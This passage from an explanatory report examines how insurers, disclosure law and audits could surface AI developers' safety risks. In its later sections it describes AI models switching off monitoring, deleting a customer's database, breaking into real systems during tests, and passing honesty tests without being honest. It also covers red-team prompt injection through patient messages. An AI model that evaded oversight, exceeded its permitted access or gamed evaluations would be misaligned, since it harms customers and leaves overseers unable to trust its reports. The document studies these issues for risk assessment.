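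At least four of the eight insurers agreed to the Statement without ever offering the scheme, so they must have had other motives, perhaps to repair their reputation or avoid tougher intervention. They also had time to prepare. According to Insurance Post's *Trade credit insurers calm the political waters*, the ABI, the insurers' trade body, told a meeting at Parliament in May 2009 that the government had first consulted it about the scheme the previous November and sworn it to secrecy. The ABI had therefore known for about five months that public support was under discussion when it published its principles.

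Mandelson also acknowledged that some insurers had cut cover because of the strain on their own capital. Insurers would be reluctant to give policyholders that reason. If a policyholder asked why its limit had been withdrawn, the insurer might cite the buyer's weak accounts, perhaps truthfully, without mentioning that it also needed to reduce its total exposure. Even with the promise to give reasons, no one could detect that omission without comparing the explanation with the insurer's own files.

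### The £5 billion scheme that few suppliers used

The scheme offered a "top-up" to suppliers whose insurers had reduced their cover. A supplier could restore its cover to the original level or double what the private insurer still offered, whichever was lower. If the insurer had cut the hardware chain's limit from £300,000, the paint manufacturer could have bought the following amounts:

| Insurer's new limit | Government top-up | Total cover |
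|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | £100,000 | £300,000 |
| £100,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| None | None | None |

The private insurer bore the first part of any loss, so it had a reason not to leave the government with the risk of bad buyers. The top-up lasted six months and at first cost 2 percent of the extra cover, or £2,000 for £100,000. This was expensive compared with ordinary cover, which would cost about £600 for the same amount and period at the rate of 0.2 percent of sales in Allianz Trade's example, assuming 60-day terms and full use of the limit. Private rates were higher during the recession, so the real difference was probably smaller.

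The government announced up to £5 billion of cover. By the end of 2009, when the scheme closed, 76 suppliers had bought 109 policies worth £18.6 million, or less than 0.4 percent of the £5 billion. The scheme had collected £117,000 from suppliers and paid a single claim of £81,000.

Much of the problem was timing. Insurers had made many of their cuts in late 2008, but the scheme covered only reductions made since 1 April 2009. At the meeting in Parliament, the British Retail Consortium called the scheme "too little, too late". Demand was lower than expected, and in June the government backdated the scheme to October 2008. Shaun Purrington of Atradius welcomed the change in Accountancy Age's *Collapse cover scheme extended* (2009). In August the government halved the price to 1 percent and doubled the maximum cover a supplier could purchase for one buyer to £2 million, but few suppliers responded.

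The scheme's bigger flaw was that it gave nothing to suppliers that had lost all their cover on a buyer. The National Audit Office found that businesses had suffered more from complete withdrawals of cover than from reductions. It also found that the business department had known almost nothing about trade credit insurance before the crisis. Edward Rimmer, the head of a company that lends against unpaid invoices, called the lack of help for suppliers that had lost all their cover "a glaring omission" in Accountancy Age's *£5bn government trade credit scheme is branded a failure* (2009). Fabrice Desnos of Euler Hermes defended the government's refusal to accept risks that private insurers would not cover.

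Some suppliers may not have needed the help. In *Changes To Government's Trade Credit Insurance Top Up Scheme* (2009), the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills said the government had evidence that businesses were managing their customers' credit more actively and depending less on insurance. But low demand for the scheme does not show that the insurers' cuts did little harm, because the suppliers that had lost the most could not apply.

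The design also meant that the government relied on the insurers' judgement without testing it. If an insurer withdrew all its cover on a sound company, that company's suppliers could get no top-up either. Insurers ended 20 of the 109 policies by withdrawing the private cover on which the top-up depended. France had gone further and offered cover where insurers had withdrawn completely. Jane Milne of the British Retail Consortium told the meeting that British retailers did not want a scheme that "second guesses the market". So the consortium, unlike Grimsey, was not asking for a public assessor to judge each buyer independently.

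The requirement to sign the Statement had no practical effect after the scheme closed on 31 December 2009. It had given insurers an official reason to sign, but only for eight months.

### Reinsurance during the pandemic

In 2020 governments feared that insurers would withdraw cover again and, as the ESRB describes, that defaults could then spread from one company to another. That April, insurers in the British market were still protecting 13,000 suppliers against default by 650,000 buyers, on trade worth £171 billion, according to Clifford Chance's *Trade credit insurance backstop for coronavirus-related risk* (2020).

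This time the government chose to reinsure the insurers, an option it had rejected in 2009. It announced the Trade Credit Reinsurance Scheme on 4 June 2020. The scheme protected insurers against losses so that they would not cut suppliers' cover, whereas the top-up scheme had required each supplier to apply after its insurer had already done so. A supplier could keep its existing policy and might not notice that the government was involved.

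The arrangement exposed taxpayers to the insurers' losses. In a ministerial statement in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2020), the government told Parliament that the scheme was a contingent liability, meaning a cost that the state bears only if certain events occur. Parliament needed to know about this possible cost, but informing it did not require anyone to publish the insurers' views of individual buyers.

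The scheme continued into 2021. According to the business department's *Trade credit reinsurance scheme rules 2021*, it aimed to support businesses by having insurers maintain their cover and credit limits. The scheme helped trade continue, but it also weakened the link between an insurer's decision and its opinion of the buyer. In normal times, a supplier whose insurer keeps a £300,000 limit on the hardware chain can take some comfort from it, since the insurer would lose money if the chain failed. With the government sharing the losses, the insurer might have kept the same limit on a chain it expected to fail.

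### What insurers promise now

In November 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the ABI released a new Trade Credit Insurance Guide for businesses facing uncertainty (Intelligent Insurer, *ABI issues post-Brexit guidelines on trade credit insurance cover*, 2016). The ABI now says on its trade credit insurance web page that when a policyholder asks for more cover on a customer, the insurer will approve or refuse "with a clear and timely explanation".

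The newer wording differs from the 2009 promise, which concerned decisions to stop or sharply cut existing cover. A supplier that asks to raise a limit from £300,000 to £400,000 can now expect an explanation, but the wording does not cover a supplier whose limit falls to zero without any request. That supplier should still learn many of the reasons for the cut from the insurer's warnings about customers in difficulty. The page does not mention the 2009 Statement, and it is unclear whether insurers still consider themselves bound by it.

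The ABI presents access to the insurer's "extensive information network" as one of the benefits of buying a policy. An insurer that published its warnings would give everyone a service that its policyholders pay for.

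## What the law makes a policyholder tell its insurer

The ABI's principles were voluntary promises by insurers, but a policyholder's duties to its insurer come from law, and a company that breaks them can lose its cover.

A company insuring its vans has to volunteer unfavourable facts to the insurer, a standard lawyers call "utmost good faith". In most other contracts, each side has to look after itself. A company selling a used van, for example, must not lie about it but can usually keep quiet about a worn gearbox.

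### Why insurance demands more candour

The standard goes back to a dispute over insurance on Fort Marlborough, an East India Company trading post on Sumatra. Roger Carter was in charge of the fort in 1759 and kept his own stock of goods there. He wrote to his brother in London asking for insurance against a European attack. On 9 May 1760 the underwriter Charles Boehm agreed to pay £10,000 if a foreign enemy took the fort. The French had already taken it in April, but news took at least six months to reach London by ship.

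Boehm refused to pay because Carter had known much more than Boehm did. The historian Robin Pearson recounts in *Carter v Boehm* that Carter had received a letter reporting that the French had considered attacking the fort. Carter had also told the Company's directors that nobody could defend it against them. According to the law report in vLex's *Carter v Boehm*, Boehm's lawyers pointed out that even the broker doubted Boehm would have taken the risk if he had seen the letters.

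A jury of merchants still found for Carter, and in 1766 the court refused Boehm a new trial. In *Carter v Boehm*, Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, explained that usually only the insured knows the facts needed to estimate a risk. The underwriter has to trust what he is told, so the insured must not let him sign without knowing them. But Mansfield said the insured may be "innocently silent" about what the underwriter already knows, ought to know or chooses not to ask about. Carter's lawyers had argued that every merchant in London knew how weak the fort was. By the same reasoning, an AI insurer could probably not complain that a developer had failed to mention a risk report published on the developer's website.

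### The duty of fair presentation

Britain's *Insurance Act 2015* gives businesses a "duty of fair presentation". Before the contract starts, a business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. Failing that, it must disclose enough to show that the insurer needs to ask more questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to take the risk, and on what terms. The business must also present the information clearly, so it could not hide a serious incident in 10,000 pages of test logs.

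Under the Act, a company knows what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. Suppose a safety researcher at an AI developer sees a model switch off its own monitoring during a test, but tells none of them. The developer does not legally "know" about the incident. But it "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search would reveal, and a search that skipped the safety team is unlikely to be reasonable. A manager who suspects a problem and deliberately avoids asking about it also counts as knowing.

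The search has limits, though. In 2025 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a shipowner whose sole director had not mentioned that he faced charges. According to Reed Smith's *Court of Appeal clarifies war risks policy exclusions*, the court found that a family that did not know about the charges made the real decisions. The director therefore did not count as senior management, and the company did not have to ask him questions that would have served no purpose.

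A recent case suggests how the duty might apply to AI incidents. Cometsambre, a Belgian scrap metal dealer, insured itself against claims from the owners of ships it chartered. After about 12 years without a fire, it had five between May 2020 and October 2021, three on ships and two on the quayside. None led to a claim, and Cometsambre did not mention them when it renewed its policy in 2022. That June, another fire, on the ship Lowlands Mimosa, led to a large claim, and the insurer refused to pay.

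In July 2026 the High Court sided with the insurer. Hill Dickinson's *Breach of duty of fair presentation of risk leads to avoidance* (2026) explains that the fires were material even though they had cost the insurer nothing, because they suggested that the risk had changed. The court thought it was only luck that two of the fires had started on the quayside and not on board. If courts took the same view of AI, a developer might have to disclose its agent's failed attempts to delete a customer's database as well as the successful ones.

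The same insurer had renewed a more open dealer's policy after the dealer disclosed two fires and surveyors inspected its cargo, according to CMS's *Commercial Court upholds avoidance of insurance policy*. But that dealer paid six times as much as Cometsambre.

In *Insurance Act 2015*, HFW, the law firm that represented the insurer, calls the judgment a rare success for underwriters. An insurer can weaken its position by asking narrow questions. In 2025, for example, the High Court held that Zurich had implicitly given up its right to some information about a dental business, according to Edwin Coe's *Clarity in proposal form questions and implied waivers of disclosure*. Cometsambre's questionnaire had asked only about past claims, but the insurer had given up nothing because Cometsambre's own broker had written it. An AI insurer that wrote its own form and asked only about incidents that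 led to lawsuits might lose the right to hear about other incidents.

### What a breach costs

Before the 2015 Act, an insurer could treat the whole contract as void for any breach of the duty. The Act now makes the remedy depend on the policyholder's state of mind and on what the insurer would have done with the missing information. An insurer that would have sold the same policy at the same price has no remedy. The Act's schedule, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, sets out the others:

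| Kind of breach | What the insurer would have done | What the insurer may do now |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | Refused cover or changed its terms | Refuse all claims and keep the premium |
| Innocent or careless | Refused cover | Refuse all claims, but return the premium |
| Innocent or careless | Added conditions | Apply those conditions to the claim |
| Innocent or careless | Charged more | Reduce the payment in proportion |

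Suppose a developer accidentally leaves several incidents out of its application and pays £200,000 for £10 million of cover. The insurer would have charged £500,000 if it had known about them. The developer then has an insured loss of £10 million:

£200,000 ÷ £500,000 × £10 million = £4 million

The developer bears the other £6 million. This leaves it with roughly the cover that £200,000 would have bought at the correct price, so the reduction compensates the insurer without punishing the developer. To refuse the whole claim, the insurer would have to prove either that the developer acted deliberately or recklessly, or that the insurer would not have sold the policy at all had it known the facts.

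### Rescission in the United States

American insurance law varies by state. The main remedy is rescission, which cancels the contract as though it had never existed.

California's rules matter because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, although a policy can be written under another state's law. The state's insurance code, reproduced in Justia's *Insurance Code Article 1. Concealment* (2010), requires each side to share material facts that the other has no means of finding out. If a company fails to share such a fact, even unintentionally, the insurer can rescind the policy. So the developer in the example might lose all £10 million for an honest mistake that would cost it £6 million in Britain.

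In California, a policyholder doesn't have to share its own judgement of the facts, even when the insurer asks. A developer might have to disclose that a model had failed a safety test, but not that its researchers expected the next model to be dangerous. In Britain, by contrast, the worries that led a company to seek insurance can be material.

New York and Illinois focus on false statements. In New York, a false statement is material only if the insurer would have refused the contract had it known the truth (New York State Senate, *Representations by the insured*, 2014). This includes honest mistakes. *Even an Innocent Material Mistake on an Insurance Application* (New York Appellate Digest, 2017) reports on an owner who lost his cover because he had described a three-family house as a two-family one. In Illinois, the false statement must appear in the policy or the written application,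 and the insurer must show that the applicant meant to deceive it or that the statement materially affected the risk (Illinois General Assembly, *Misrepresentations and false warranties*).

### A false answer about passwords

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with 150 employees, bought a $1 million cyber insurance policy from Travelers in April 2022. Travelers had asked whether ICS required administrators to use multi-factor authentication, which means proving their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. ICS answered "yes", and its chief executive signed the form.

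In May hackers installed ransomware on ICS's servers. When ICS reported the attack, Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only to protect its firewall. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy. In its complaint, quoted in Health-ISAC's *Hacking Health Care* (2022), Travelers also asked the court to declare that it had "no duty to indemnify or defend" ICS, including for the May attack.

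Travelers might have lost at trial. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* notes that the question on the application did not mention servers. A second form did, but a jury might have decided that a password plus a security badge for the server room was enough. ICS had also certified its answers only to the best of its "knowledge and belief", so Travelers might have had to prove that ICS knew they were false. An AI insurer could face similar arguments if it asked whether a developer "tests its models before release" without specifying which tests or which model version.

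The court never had to decide, because on 26 August the two companies jointly asked it to declare the policy void from the start, with each side paying its own costs (Insurance Journal, 2022). The court entered the agreed order on 30 August, according to Bortnick and Meer's *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS*. The case shows that a company can lose its cover over a false security statement, but it sets little precedent on how false a statement must be to void a policy.

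Travelers had some warning, because ICS had disclosed an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, in which hackers used an administrator's username and password, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). ICS said it had since improved its security. Travelers apparently accepted this along with the signed forms, and said it learned the truth only after the second attack. Bortnick and Meer advise insurers to use external scans and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. A penetration test could well have found a gap inside ICS's network that an external scan might have missed.

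The agreement also removed cover for "any person or entity" under the policy. If a court rescinded an AI developer's liability insurance in this way over a false answer, people harmed by the developer's system could lose their best chance of being paid.

### Clauses that keep information coming

The duty of fair presentation applies before a policy starts, when the parties change it, and at each renewal, which English courts treat as a new contract. An AI developer could release several models between renewals, so an insurer that wants to hear about them sooner needs other clauses in the policy.

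A warranty is a promise that something is true or will remain true. For example, a developer might promise that a person approves every change its coding agents make to customers' live systems. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, breaking a warranty generally suspends cover until the policyholder fixes the breach. If the approvals stop in March and resume in April, the insurer does not have to pay for an accident in March but does have to pay for one in May. The insurer also can't use the lapse to refuse an unrelated claim, such as one over a chatbot that reproduced copyrighted text. FindLaw's *Warranty defined; effect of breach* sets out a similar rule in New York, where an insurer can refuse a claim over a breach only if the breach materially increased the risk of that kind of loss.

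A warranty gives the developer a reason to keep the safeguard in place, but the insurer may not learn of a lapse until it investigates a claim. Notice clauses address this by requiring the policyholder to report certain events. Trade credit insurers rely on such clauses to learn from sellers when buyers pay late.

Many liability policies cover claims made during the policy year, even if the underlying mistake happened earlier. These policies often let the policyholder report "circumstances", meaning events that could lead to a claim later. If a claim follows, it falls under the policy in force at the time of the report. A developer therefore has a self-interested reason to report an incident before anyone sues, because next year's insurer might exclude it. But reporting could also raise next year's premium, and a developer that thinks a lawsuit is unlikely may prefer to say nothing.

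After a claim, a cooperation clause typically requires the policyholder to hand over records and help the insurer investigate. An insurer defending a developer in court could use this clause to interview engineers and read logs. It would then learn a lot about one accident, but perhaps little about the developer's other systems.

American commercial policies commonly let the insurer inspect the policyholder's premises and examine its records, even before anything goes wrong, but do not require it to. They also commonly state that inspections concern only insurability and premiums, and that the insurer does not guarantee safety. If an AI insurer used the same wording, outsiders would have little basis for relying on its inspections. A right to visit an AI developer's offices would also be of limited use unless the policy gave the insurer access to the models and their logs.

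### When the developer is not the policyholder

A developer that buys its own insurance owes the insurer all these duties. If it hides a Replit-style deletion of a customer's database, it risks losing its cover when it makes a claim. The insurer does not have to sue, because it still has the money and can refuse to pay.

Suppose a hospital group bought the cover and the insurer assessed the developer whose model the group used. In trade credit insurance, the seller owes the duty of fair presentation, as Addleshaw Goddard's *The Life-Cycle of a Credit Insurance Claim* sets out, so by analogy the hospital group would owe it rather than the developer. The group's reasonable search can include information held by others, so it might have to ask the developer about known incidents. If the developer declined to answer, having asked would probably be enough.

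The hospital group could fill the gap through its own contract with the developer, which might require the developer to report serious incidents within a few days, answer the insurer's questions and let the hospital group pass on what it learns. Under English law, the contract could also let the insurer enforce these terms directly. A large hospital group might obtain such terms, but a small clinic would probably have to accept the developer's standard contract. The insurer could help by refusing to cover businesses whose suppliers had not agreed to these terms.

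Clifford Chance's *The Claim Game* (2025) notes that trade credit policies often contain confidentiality clauses, which may stop the seller from telling the buyer that the insurance exists. If an AI insurer copied such a clause, its policyholders could not tell a developer why they needed its incident records.

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation). If a faulty model shut down the hospital group's appointments, the insurer could pay for the disruption and then sue the developer to recover the money. The risk of being sued gives the developer a reason to prevent accidents, and a lawsuit could force it to produce documents. But the insurer gets no better rights than the hospital group had, so a contract that capped the developer's liability at a year's fees would also cap the insurer's claim.

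Fraud law applies even without a contract. If the developer knowingly gives the insurer false test results and the insurer relies on them, the insurer may be able to sue for its losses. But fraud law mainly covers lies, and a developer that refuses to answer has usually not committed fraud. The insurer would also have to prove what the developer knew, which is much harder than showing that Cometsambre should have mentioned its fires. A developer without a contract could therefore withhold every near miss as long as it avoided false or misleading statements.

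### Where the duty stops

A policyholder has to disclose only what matters to the risk it is insuring. In California, it does not have to volunteer facts that matter only to risks the policy excludes, although it must answer if the insurer asks about them. Suppose a developer's policy excludes losses from anyone using its models to make weapons. A test showing that a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen might be the developer's most important safety result, but the developer would not have to volunteer it unless it also affected an insured risk. Each new exclusion can therefore reduce what the insurer learns.

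An insurer is also most likely to look for false statements after a claim. According to Taft, cyber insurers then search application documents for anything that might let them cancel the policy. The process can take years. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025) describes an Illinois dispute in which Call One asked its insurer, Berkley, to pay for a lawsuit in 2019. Berkley refused to pay for the settlement, and Call One sued. The court then upheld Berkley's right to rescind the policy because of false statements in a renewal application.

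This delay can make lying profitable. In the earlier example, the honest premium was £500,000, and suppose the developer instead gets it down to £200,000 by lying. It saves £300,000 a year. If it has a 4 percent chance each year of a £10 million claim, and the insurer always discovers the lie when it investigates, the lie costs the developer an average of £400,000 a year in lost cover:

0.04 × £10 million = £400,000

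Honesty is then cheaper. But if the insurer discovers only half of such lies, the average cost of lying falls to £200,000 and lying pays. In this example, the insurer has to catch at least three-quarters of lies for honesty to be cheaper. This calculation leaves out the damage to the developer's reputation and the risk of prosecution, both of which would make lying less attractive.

A developer can also reduce the chance of being caught by making fewer claims. If a customer demands £50,000 over a deleted database, the developer might pay quietly instead of making a claim that could lead the insurer to examine its logs. A notice clause might require the developer to report the incident anyway, but the insurer can't enforce the clause without knowing about the incident.

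## What safety evidence an insurer could demand from an AI developer

An AI developer that buys insurance has to answer the insurer's questions honestly, but the insurer still needs to know what to ask. A trade credit insurer can start with a company's accounts. There is no single equivalent document for AI, so insurers combine questionnaires, audits and tests of the system.

### What AI insurers ask for now

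Most insurance specifically for AI covers businesses that use AI or build products on another company's model. For example, the Canadian firm Armilla offers cover through Lloyd's for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The reinsurer Munich Re backs the performance guarantees that AI vendors give their customers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) arranges insurance for AI agents, and the lead author on *Underwriting the Agent Economy* works there.

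These products are not designed to cover a model developer such as Anthropic against a catastrophe caused by its models. Trout and colleagues think covering such catastrophes will require new institutions, possibly including a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders.

What an insurer learns depends partly on who buys the cover. If a hospital group insures its AI appointments agent, the insurer will want to know which tools the agent can use and when a person checks its work, but it may never ask how Anthropic trained the underlying model.

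AIUC also publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To be certified, a company must pass technical tests of its agent, repeated every quarter, and an audit of its controls. A certificate saves the underwriter work but isn't enough to set the premium. Trout and colleagues point out that a certified agent trading shares for a broker is much riskier than the same agent summarising a law firm's internal documents. AIUC would benefit if other insurers adopted its standard, so Trout and colleagues' enthusiasm for certification deserves some caution.

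The paper suggests that underwriters first find out whether an agent talks to customers or only to staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and whether it works alone or with other agents. The underwriter would then ask for records such as pre-launch test logs, post-launch incident logs, and figures on how often staff override the agent.

Some of the most useful questions may be about people. An underwriter could ask who manages the AI risk, what authority that person has, and whether they can explain basic precautions such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of three things: process input from untrusted sources, read private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The hospital group's agent reads messages from anyone who writes in, sees patients' records and changes bookings, so it probably breaks the rule.

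But a questionnaire records only one moment in the year, and applicants often give wrong answers, as the manufacturer ICS apparently did about its use of multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues therefore want underwriters to rely more on tests by outside specialists.

The simplest tests are benchmarks, which give comparable scores across models but little information about a particular hospital's agent. A performance evaluation tests the agent on the work it will do, such as booking appointments for simulated patients. In red teaming, testers attack the system. They might hide an instruction in a patient's message that tells the agent to reveal other people's records, and they should persist, because refusals often weaken by the tenth message. In chaos testing, the team deliberately introduces a fault. If several agents work together, testers could make one send false data and check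 whether the others pass it on.

### How a test score becomes a premium

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the premium:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity is what an incident costs, probability is the chance that the agent causes one each time someone uses it, and exposure is how much people use it. The other terms adjust for the system's safeguards, the riskiness of the sector, and the chance that one fault will hit many policyholders at once.

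Suppose that the hospital group's agent makes 200,000 bookings a year. In a test of 10,000 simulated bookings it makes two harmful mistakes, a rate of 0.02 percent, and the insurer expects each such mistake to cost £2,000:

£2,000 × 0.0002 × 200,000 = £80,000

The insurer multiplies this by 0.9 because the agent has a good safety filter, by 1.5 because mistakes in health care are dangerous, and by 1.2 because many of its other customers use the same model. It wants a 10 percent profit margin:

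£80,000 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = £144,000

The test score replaces past claims, which are scarce and involve older systems. It also measures this particular agent, whereas an insurer that relied on industry averages would charge careful and careless hospitals the same premium.

However, two mistakes are very few to base a price on. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 mistakes per 10,000 bookings, so the right premium could be anywhere from about £17,000 to £520,000. If the testers ran 100,000 simulations and found 20 mistakes, the premium range would narrow to about £88,000 to £222,000. Simulations are cheap to run, so narrowing the range is fairly easy, but it is harder to make simulated patients behave like real ones.

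The filter discount could also count the filter's effect twice, because the failure rate already reflects that effect if the filter was on during the test.

The method works much less well for rare disasters. If 10,000 tests produce no disaster, the insurer can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Testers would need about 30 million tests without a disaster to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in ten million.

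Trout and colleagues propose red teaming as a way to estimate how bad the worst incident could be. If determined attackers can't make an agent leak patient records, a huge privacy claim becomes less likely. But this result shows only that those attackers failed in the time they had. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had a related problem when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported in June that the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do.

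Insurers in other fields give large discounts for safety. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' reports, and cyber insurers discount premiums by up to 25 percent for excellent security. In the example, a 25 percent discount would save the hospital group £36,000 a year, which might pay for a good deal of testing. Trout and colleagues would also have insurers charge less to applicants that give evaluators deeper access, since the quality of a test depends on what the testers can see.

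### Testing again as systems change

A test result applies to the system the testers examined. If Anthropic updates its model in March, the hospital group's January score may no longer be accurate, even if the group has changed nothing.

Trout and colleagues would at first handle this with frequent audits. An auditor would check all the controls once a year, and testers would repeat the technical tests about every quarter, using the latest attack methods. Each audit would have two rounds. After the first, the insurer would help the policyholder fix any problems the auditor had found. If the policyholder had not fixed them by the second, it would pay more or lose its cover.

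They expect this to be too laborious for small customers, so they would later have insurers get data directly from model developers and cloud companies. A developer could tell the insurer which version of the model a customer uses, whether the customer has switched off the content filters, and how often the developer blocks the customer's requests. It could also show whether an agent is moving into riskier work, such as from customer support into financial advice.

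The developer would then provide information about its customers. Anthropic could tell an insurer everything about how the hospital group uses Claude without revealing anything about dangerous behaviour in its own tests. To learn about the developer itself, the insurer would have to ask for other evidence.

Property insurance has a precedent for combining many such measurements into one score. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office rates communities from 0 to 105.5 on their fire crews, equipment and water supply, and insurers charge less where the rating is better. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for AI agents. But property insurers can use records from more than a century of fires to check whether a better water supply reduces claims. Nobody yet has comparable records for AI safeguards, so the first scores would rest largely on judgement.

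Good records also help after something goes wrong. If the hospital group has kept logs of what its agent did, the insurer can compare what happened with what the group said in its application. It can also rerun the same prompts on the model alone to see whether the fault lay with the model or with how the group had set it up. Without logs, the insurer would have to rely on the group's account.

### Financial evidence and its nearest AI equivalents

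An insurer assessing an AI developer would want evidence as useful as the accounts, audits, payment reports and visits that trade credit insurers use. Each has a rough equivalent in AI.

| Financial evidence | What exists for AI | Who checks it | How quickly it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Risk reports, with no common format | The developer, and sometimes an outside reviewer | Within weeks or months, as new models arrive |
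| Auditors | A few outside evaluators, each on terms agreed with the developer | No established supervisor | Sometimes within days or weeks |
| Payment records | Logs of what models did | Mostly the developer | The facts last, but a new model may fail differently |
| Site visits | Test access to models, and recently desks inside a company | The evaluators who visit | As soon as the model changes or the access ends |

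Developers have no equivalent of accounting standards for reporting risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could clearly prove wrong. For example, a developer can report a good score on a test of its model's honesty, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the model is honest or has learned to pass the test.

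An insurer could make some comparisons between companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A shared assessment like this is closer to what an insurer needs than four reports, each designed by the company it covers. But it was a pilot, and an insurer would want it repeated regularly.

A developer can also discover that an earlier risk report was wrong, much as a company may have to correct its accounts. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, filters meant to catch questions about biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations with its models, and it revised the verdict it had published in February (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). If an insurer had asked in February whether Anthropic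 used such filters, an honest employee would probably have said yes. Only someone who tested the contractors' system or checked its settings would have found the problem.

Risk reports also go out of date faster than accounts. Anthropic's August report, published on the 14th, described the models the company had on 15 July. On 1 September, METR published an evaluation of a newer model, Mythos 5.1. McCain's accounts were 21 months old when its suppliers' insurer called them too old to use, but a risk report might be missing the developer's latest model 18 days after publication.

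Payment records have the weakest equivalent in AI. Suppliers see late payments for themselves, but the developer usually holds the logs of what an AI model did, so the insurer has to rely on the developer to search them well.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it can be for a developer to find all of its own incidents, even when it tries. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three such incidents and announced them in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found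 nothing else as serious.

An insurer that had asked Anthropic for incident data in July would have received only three incidents, because Anthropic had not yet found the fourth. Anthropic found it because it was preparing material for an outsider, which suggests that an insurer's request could itself lead a developer to find incidents it had missed. But the final search relied on Anthropic's own model to review Anthropic's logs, so an insurer could ask an evaluator to check a random sample by hand, including some transcripts that the first scan had passed over.

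Site visits are most like evaluators' tests of a model, and evaluators' access has grown quickly. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to run its own tests and could see the model's reasoning. Most of its evidence still came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could edit the published summary.

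In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis. No trade credit insurer gets terms this favourable from the buyers it visits. But METR has to do far more work than a credit analyst, and few organisations have the staff to do it.

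### What a frontier AI audit would add

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose turning such arrangements into a profession. Frontier AI means systems no more than about a year behind the most capable. Auditors would use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. They would examine whole companies as well as individual models, because a company's internal use of a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, and weak security could let someone steal the model.

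The auditors might see a model's inner workings, its training records, the company's allocation of computing power, and the minutes of meetings where safety decisions were made. They could also interview staff. To protect secrets, a developer could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise documents that no outsider may read.

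The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | What it involves | Whether auditors can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes; recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
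| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

The last row is the most worrying for an insurer, because no audit available today could rule out that a developer had deceived the auditor about something important. The insurer would therefore still need the legal duties and remedies described earlier, and it could be years before an audit could replace them.

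An insurer could write the levels into a policy, for example by requiring a level 1 audit before cover starts and offering a lower premium for level 2. This would be clearer than requiring "an independent audit", which a developer could satisfy by paying for an undemanding one.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. A finding might apply only to one version of a model, and would lapse when the developer replaced that version. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. They would also conduct a review after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to detect smaller changes in between. An insurer could tie its own reviews to the same events instead of waiting for the annual renewal.

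Keeping auditors independent is difficult because the company under audit usually pays them. The proposal would create a body to supervise auditors, limit the movement of staff between auditors and developers, and require auditors to disclose their financial ties. It also suggests finding other ways to pay them. An insurer could pay for the audit instead, but whether it would want a demanding one depends on its own incentives.

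*Frontier AI Auditing* names insurers among the groups that need reliable checks on AI safety. But it lists boards, executives and sometimes regulators as the recipients of the full audit, and says other outsiders could get a summary or a redacted version. An insurer that wanted the full audit would therefore have to demand it in the policy.

The two proposals do not independently support each other, because Trout and several people from AVERI, the auditing nonprofit where Brundage works, co-wrote both papers. METR staff also contributed to the one on auditing.

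### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report shows what an insurer could learn from a developer's public documents and what it would miss. The misalignment section considers whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

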